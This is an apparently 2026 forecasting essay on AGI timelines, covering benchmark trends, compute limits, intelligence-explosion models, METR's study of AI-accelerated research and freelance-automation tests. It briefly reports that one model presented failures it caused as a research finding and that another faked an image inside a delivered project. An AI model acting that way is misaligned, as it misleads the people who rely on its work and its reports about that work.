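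The best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, although Epoch AI warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. To check whether the speedup was real, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Two separate straight lines predicted best for three of the measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks.

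The three measures are not independent, though. AI companies train their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and from 2024 they did much more of this training through reinforcement learning. Progress on all three measures could therefore have sped up while the pace of progress on other kinds of task stayed the same.

There is little sign of another change of pace at the frontier in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 ten months later, a rate of about 14 points a year. METR, however, estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Both results can be right if Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

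### What mathematics shows about generality

AI has improved most strikingly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of roughly 350 problems, most of them private, that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, often a large number. The best score rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected 135 of the problems and removed another 12 in June (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If some of the old answers were wrong, models had been losing points for correct solutions, so the true improvement was probably a little smaller than the difference between the scores.

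OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that these include 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, along with their solutions. But this access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5 Pro, which over two runs in 2025 solved three of those 28 problems and five of the other 20.

In 2026 AI also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. It settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Both were among the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

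Ordinary mathematicians use AI too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial contribution to the research. In September, Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection.

These proofs required new ideas and very long arguments. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence, though, because mathematics is easy to check and to practise, and nearly everything a mathematician needs to know is written down.

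Skill does seem to carry over between subjects in which a computer can check the answers. Models that are good at mathematics, for example, are usually good at software, and vice versa. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index and 164 on the software version, a gap equal to only about five months of progress at recent rates. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software version, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but was two points behind it on the general index.

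No comparable index exists for judgement, where METR's first results suggest that models are much further behind. The mathematical results are therefore better evidence of when the automated coder will arrive than of when AI will meet LEAP's definition.

### How long can the inputs keep growing?

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and much of AI's progress has depended on that growth. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a single run could be by 2030, given four physical limits:

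| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (arithmetic operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 10,000 times |
| Supply of chips | 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 45,000 times |
| Training data | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 100,000 times |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 1,500,000 times |

These are central estimates with wide ranges. The data estimate assumes that developers can train on images, video and audio as well as text. The last limit exists because a model has to process data one layer at a time, so beyond some point adding chips no longer makes training faster.

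Electrical power is the tightest limit on training compute, but it still allows a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4, about as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it will reach that level 6.6 years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, in late 2029.

Companies have so far built quickly enough to stay on this path. Epoch AI expected a single site to have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, and in late 2025 it projected that several American AI data centres would each reach about 1 gigawatt during 2026.

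Funding may limit AI training runs before electricity does. Epoch AI said that runs on this scale would depend on companies' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, much of it for AI, and Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion. Revenue has also grown. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. That rate may not last. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

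Even with strong sales, the growth has to slow at some point. If the largest training run cost $5 billion in 2026 and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $405 billion in 2030 and $11 trillion in 2033, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. Nobody could pay for that unless AI had made the economy much larger by then.

Slower growth in computing power would slow progress but not stop it, because chips and algorithms would still improve. Suppose that computing power now grows 4-fold a year and better algorithms add another 3-fold, so that their combined effect doubles 3.6 times a year. If companies stopped raising their budgets, computing power might grow only 1.4-fold a year, from cheaper chips. The combined effect would then double 2.1 times a year, and a horizon that had doubled every 7 months would take about 12 months to double. Algorithmic progress could also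 slow, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If it slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the horizon would take about 23 months to double.

How much this matters depends on how far AI still has to go when the slowdown comes. The table repeats the extrapolation to a working month, first from 3.1 hours and then from a starting point 33 times lower, the gap Naam found between METR-style tasks and OpenAI's real ones. The last row assumes budgets stop growing at the end of 2030.

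| Assumptions | Doubling every 4.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR-style tasks | June 2028 | August 2029 |
| Real work, no slowdown | May 2030 | August 2032 |
| Real work, slowdown after 2030 | May 2030 | Late 2033 to spring 2036 |

The slowdown makes no difference in the fast column, where AI reaches the target before the money runs out, but it can add almost four years in the slow column. If Naam is right that the horizon also grows more slowly on real work, AI would still have most of the way to go in 2030, and the delay would be much longer. A forecaster who expects AGI to come mainly from more computing power should therefore consider it more likely to arrive in any one of the next few years than in any one year of the mid-2030s.

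## Could AI make the missing discoveries itself?

Many forecasters with the shortest timelines accept that AGI may need new ideas, but expect AI to find them. If AI could do AI research, a huge number of fast automated researchers could work on continual learning and sample efficiency, and the slow rate of past breakthroughs would be a poor guide to the future. AI already seems to be speeding up research at leading companies. It is much less certain that the speed-up can sustain itself, or that it would give AI the abilities it still lacks.

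### From mathematics to AI research

Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says progress in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

Toby Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training recipe that works. A machine that tried thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore be more useful to the company than to mathematicians.

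Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of them had already identified its main ingredient, attention, as a good way to pass information across long texts. If he is right, one of the field's biggest discoveries came largely from combining known parts. But this is easier to see in hindsight, because a researcher in 2015 could have combined known parts in many other ways, most of which would have failed.

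### Is progress in AI research easy to check?

Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, has good automatic checks. The simplest is a model's loss on text it has not seen. Patel also suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves, and testing whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. These measures don't depend on how the AI works, so they could show whether a new paradigm is better than the transformer.

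Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, says that defining the right measure is most of the work. Developers who train an AI to raise a score often get a higher score without the ability they wanted. Patel replies that a real improvement in learning shows up on many measures at once, as it did with the transformer and reasoning models.

His answer is more convincing for some abilities than for others. Loss is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do, and leading models now do extremely well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games but cannot learn a job. A test of whether an AI gets better at a job over six months could take six months to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar obstacles in today's research, where goals are often ambiguous and it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

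Wu also asks where the training data would come from. Most of the gains in pretraining data came from better filtering and machine-generated text. That work needs no expertise outside machine learning, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too. Reinforcement learning is harder to automate because each new skill requires so many human experts. AI researchers could avoid that by inventing a method that learns from far fewer examples, but this is one of the discoveries the argument was supposed to show AI could make.

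*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how the process could disappoint even if AI research sped up a great deal, because AI might keep getting better at raising its scores on AI research benchmarks without improving much at broader, economically valuable work. Patel expects broad improvement because GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything, although both have uneven abilities. That is good evidence that progress tends to spread across tasks. But between those two models, companies also greatly increased their computing power and bought a lot of expert data, and AI systems doing only software research would not have similar increases.

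### When does the process speed itself up?

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Most models of it use an equation that economists developed for innovation in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a version equivalent to this:

growth rate of A = θ × I<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

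- A is the efficiency of the software. When A doubles, a company can get the same performance from half the computing power.
- I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones.

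As long as people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. If β is 0.8 and λ is 1, then each time A doubles, the company needs 1.74 (2<sup>0.8</sup>) times as many researchers to keep the same growth rate.

Now suppose AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

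| r | λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 79% | 26 months |
| 1.25 | 1 | 87% | 35 months |
| 1.25 | 0.4 | 95% | 47 months |
| 1 | Any | 100% | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1 | 135% | 27 years |

At r = 0.7, AI still does all the research, but progress keeps slowing because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion. The two rows for r = 1.25 show that r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly.

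If r is greater than 1, the equation eventually makes A infinite, which is impossible. At r = 1.5 and λ = 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that this happens after 29 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that A can become infinite only if the time needed to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In practice, many improvements help AI researchers only after the company has trained a new model with them. In the first row of the table, the seventh doubling would take six weeks, which is shorter than many training runs. A could still grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

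### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who compared research effort with software progress in several fields. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, summarises their results as an r of about 1.25 in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. It then uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, with a range for β that spans about a factor of ten. If that range is centred on 0.32, r could be from 0.4 to 4. Google DeepMind's paper concludes that r may be high enough for an explosion, but the evidence doesn't settle the question.

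Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought reached a similar estimate in 2025, with a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

These estimates may not apply to a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may credit software with gains that more chips made possible, as with the transformer. The true r would then be lower. But an estimate that counts only reductions in the compute needed to train models leaves out the benefit of running them with less compute, and could be too low. Economists have also tested such equations mainly on economies and industries that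 grow by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than software would in an explosion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure the loop more directly. It calculates that AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, it estimates that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If the index rose by 15 points in a year, a 9% gain per point would make research 3.6 times as productive, compared with 8.1 times for a 15% gain. By this estimate, the loop was still too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, but the paper finds that it was getting stronger.

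### Can AI researchers manage without more chips?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists limited computing power among several possible bottlenecks, along with a shortage of good data and the parts of research that still need human judgement.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how much this matters. The answer depends on how easily thinking can substitute for experiments:

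| Relation between thinking and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| More thinking can easily replace experiments | r greater than 1 |
| In between, with each contributing half | r greater than 2 |
| Research needs both, and neither can replace much of the other | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves (β below zero) |

Erdil's estimate of 1.25 meets only the first condition. It would meet the middle one only if computing power contributed less than a fifth. The last condition is so demanding that, if it were true, human researchers alone could cause an explosion.

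The paper also tested which case is realistic, using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Thinking could easily replace computing power in one version of the analysis, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. Four companies and ten years are too little data to settle the question.

AI researchers might work around a shortage of chips by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, and by making software more efficient so that the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments would probably have shown the transformer's advantage, but they would not reveal the advantage of a method that works better only at large scale.

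### How much has AI sped up programmers?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%. The trial used much weaker models than today's, but it remains a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

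In a February 2026 follow-up, METR found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Lifland and colleagues report in their August update that Kokotajlo used 1.04 as a rough lower bound and estimated a speed-up of about 2 times at AI companies.

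The companies' own figures are much higher. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their average speed-up at 4 times, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

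Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that the figure still implies a large gain. Suppose a researcher used to split their time equally between coding and other work, and every project needed a fixed amount of each. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and so write only twice as much code. For code output to rise eightfold, people must be writing more code per project, presumably because it is useful to them. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher achieves. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. If code now takes almost no effort to produce, people may also write a lot that they hardly need.

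Other company figures show how much people use AI more clearly than how much they gain from it. Patel cites OpenAI's report that, over the summer, the tenth of its researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic says that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

### METR's study of Anthropic

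The most important evidence is an outside study of whether AI research has sped up. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's pace of AI research has roughly doubled since October 2025, though the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

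METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that rivals prepare their models more for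 benchmarks.

Even so, the result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

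A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total to four units without faster growth in computing power, algorithms have to contribute three.
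2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips doesn't change, progress rises with the square root of the work. Three times the progress then takes nine times the work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speed-up keeps growing.

Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they were about ten times as fast. Staff informally put the speedup at about 12 times, although METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge this. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress has sped up by 1.4 times instead of two, the first two steps of the calculation give a factor of about three instead of nine.

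### How the AI Futures model uses the loop

The AI Futures Project's model combines a feedback loop of this kind with a forecast of when AI will take over programming. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at coding and at choosing which experiments to run, a skill called "research taste". Both improvements speed up research, which makes the software more efficient and raises effective compute again. Since August, the model has also accounted for the time needed to train a new AI before researchers can benefit from an improvement. This delay makes a very fast explosion less likely.

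The authors use three methods to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the third method, Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected this gain to double every five months and thought an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

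The model treats every advance in software as a gain in efficiency, whether it comes from faster code or a replacement for the transformer, and has no separate step for discovering a new paradigm. A user who thinks AGI needs something new can allow for it by raising the effective compute that a milestone requires. But the model will still give a date for an ability that no amount of progress with current methods would produce. Its forecast therefore depends on the assumption that enough smaller gains, or the AI researchers they produce, will eventually provide whatever is missing.

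METR's study exposed a problem with the model. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits METR's figures, since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Among these, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extrapolating the share of its research that Anthropic has automated, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

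The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. The authors also haven't worked out why their model was wrong. If its structure is at fault, discarding the futures that don't fit won't correct it. METR's *Notes* include a simpler, eight-parameter model from February that predicted AI would automate 99% of AI research around 2032. That model predates the new evidence, but it shows how much two models of the same process can differ.

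### Kokotajlo, Erdil and Naam

Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research, probably in 2027. Patel's interview with him and Erdil shows that he is less sure what will happen next, but he thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot. He expects this acceleration to remove weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency.

Erdil doubts that the loop can run for long on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data. An explosion would require the loop to improve AI by many orders of magnitude before diminishing returns stop it, and he doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that it would. His own study found an r above 1 in some fields, but estimates that close to the threshold could easily be wrong, and r could fall as the easy improvements run out.

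Fairly small disagreements about each step could account for their different conclusions. Suppose one person gives an 85% chance that AI research will be fully automatic within three years, an 80% chance that this leads to a large acceleration, and an 80% chance that the acceleration supplies every missing ability, for an overall chance of 54%. If another person gives 55%, 50% and 55%, the overall chance is 15%. Those totals are close to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts, although neither gave separate figures for the steps. Forecasters in a pilot study described by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* were closer to Erdil. They gave an 18% chance that AI would compress six years of progress into two, even if it outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

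Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to keep improving extremely quickly by the standards of other technologies, but doesn't expect an explosion. Applying the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Naam concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That paper's own figures, 9% against a required 15%, imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. With so little public data, the same model can make an explosion look either close or remote.

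Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. METR reported in a note that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests, which supports his argument. Research managers may have to reject even more, because nobody has written tests for whether an experiment was worth running. AI can also produce ideas much faster than people can judge them. If AI made 90% of a project instantaneous but people still had to do the other 10%, the project would go at most ten times as fast.

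Naam also argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain their rate of progress, and Sarma and colleagues raise the same possibility. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, a tenfold improvement in software makes further progress 6.3 times as hard, so AI that made researchers 6.3 times as productive would only keep the pace steady. But this can't fully describe what is happening at Anthropic if METR is right that its pace has doubled. Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate, published six weeks later, is the best evidence so far that progress has at least sped up, but it doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to keep speeding up without more chips.

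Companies hold most of the data that could settle the argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

AI could bring AGI closer without causing an intelligence explosion. If AI doubled the rate of discoveries in the earlier illustration from 0.3 to 0.6 a year, the chance of at least three within six years would rise from 27% to 70%. METR's estimate doesn't show that AI has sped up discoveries, because it measures scores on well-specified tasks, and many small improvements can raise those scores. Nobody has yet measured whether AI speeds up discoveries on the scale of reasoning models or the transformer.

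## What does AI's effect on real work show?

Several definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, LEAP's and HLMI, are based on the work a machine can do, so AI's performance in actual jobs is fairly direct evidence of how close AGI is. By July 2026, the best agent could complete about one in six real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. AI companies' revenue has grown extremely fast, but economists still find little effect on productivity or employment across the economy.

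### Real freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built a test called the Remote Labor Index, mostly from work that freelancers had already done for clients. It has 240 projects, most of them from experienced freelancers on the website Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). One project was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of their features. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, and the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

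An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. The judges know which version is the freelancer's, which might bias them, but many of the failures in 2025 were obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and 17.6% of submissions had problems such as corrupted or empty files.

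The 2026 scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Agent | Date of result | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Manus, the best of the first group | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

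Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Chinese article *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects.

More time and better tools for the agents may explain part of the increase. In the first tests they had one hour per project and little professional software. By July they had 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. But more time and software were not enough by themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software and still scored only 4%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

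The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, which is less than the median freelancer charged. But if a client paid $150 for every attempt, including the failures, a 15.8% success rate would bring the cost of each accepted project to about $950. The client would also have to spend time checking which projects were acceptable.

Agents' odds of success on these projects (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about sevenfold in the eight months to July. If that rate continued, the automation rate would reach 50% around February 2027 and 90% around November 2027. This extrapolation is very rough because it uses only two data points and the test conditions changed between them.

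METR's time horizons do not help predict progress on this test. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. The agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that take people less time, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music.

The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out back-end programming, which AI is probably much better at than 3D design, so the automation rate for all freelance work could be higher. It also leaves out projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client, so an agent could score 100% and still be unable to do most jobs.

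### Office, legal and financial tasks

AI does much better on tests with more text and less design. Brand and Burnham compared three tests in February 2026:

| Test | Type of work | Average time for a person | Best score in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
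| GDPval | Mostly research and writing in 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |

Scores on APEX-Agents have since risen quickly. In January, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt, according to *APEX-Agents* (2026). By September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had scored 75.5% on *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard run by Mercor, which made the test. The later score is for a revised version of the test, so the two are not strictly comparable.

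APEX-Agents also uses an AI to mark the answers. When the Center for AI Safety tried this on freelance projects, its AI judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, almost three times the human judges' score. The AI judge could not reliably use the professional software needed to inspect the work. For example, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. Mismarking is probably a smaller problem for APEX-Agents, where about 90% of the answers are text and the AI marker checks for specific facts.

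Brand and Burnham think even perfect scores on the three tests would not mean AI could replace whole professions. Each task comes with complete instructions, with no chance to ask the client a question or get feedback on a draft. They expect AI that scores highly to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

To get closer to a real job, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but their output on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Epoch AI removed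 one task, making basic charts, because AI could usually do it, and now partly automates that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer versions of both models also fell short of the standard for employees.

These results help explain why people can use the same model and disagree about whether it is AGI. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, and defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. Mollick says this definition excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

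### The economic record up to late 2026

Estimates of how many companies use AI depend heavily on which companies are surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, taken at about the same time, in which 69% of businesses said they used AI. One likely reason for the difference is that the Census figure gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size.

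Hours of use are more informative than the number of companies using AI, because a company counts as a user even if its staff open a chatbot only once a week. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that American workers used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in each of those hours, total output would have risen by only 5.7%. The share of hours is probably higher now.

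Workers in the same survey reported saving time equal to about 1.6% of all working hours. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* warns that some estimates assume people use all the time they save productively.

**Revenue.** Todd's figures show that AI companies' sales are growing far faster than the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. Their revenue is still small compared with the whole economy. OpenAI's $50 billion a year is less than 0.2% of American GDP. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach about 4% of today's GDP in three years, but it hardly grew in October and November.

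**GDP and productivity.** The American economy grew by about 2.5% a year over the three years to mid-2026 while employment growth slowed to near zero, according to San Francisco Fed figures reported in *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026). Output per worker therefore rose, but Carollo and colleagues think the increase mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Quartz reports an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI had added 0.01 percentage points to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

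Building data centres has had a clearer effect than using AI. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve paper, says that planned investment in American data centres has passed $1 trillion. Many of the chips are imported, which offsets part of the resulting boost to GDP.

GDP also misses some benefits, such as free AI help with a tax form, because nobody pays for them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it.

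**Employment.** The clearest signs of an effect are among young workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether young people's employers had adopted AI, so something other than AI may have caused it.

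Companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This is a small share of the total, since American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month, and some companies may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. Overall figures may hide stronger effects in particular industries. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that in a few industries that use AI heavily, output per worker is rising fast while payrolls shrink. It also cites Goldman Sachs research that wider job losses tend not to come until a recession.

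The AI100 panel concluded in November that "AI is not yet paying its way." According to Constantin, the panel found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. But weak returns are poorer evidence about AI's abilities than weak productivity is. An AI company can sell a very useful product and still lose money because it spends more on the next model than it earns.

### Would a system close to AGI already have large effects?

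Sceptics infer from this record that AI is far from AGI. Patel made a strong version of the argument in December 2025. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, Patel argued, so companies would pay enormous sums for an AI that could do their jobs. Such an AI should also be easier to hire than a person, because it could read a company's documents in minutes. An employer who found one good AI worker could copy it, whereas any new human employee might do the job badly. Patel concluded that people who blame slow adoption are making excuses for abilities that AI lacks.

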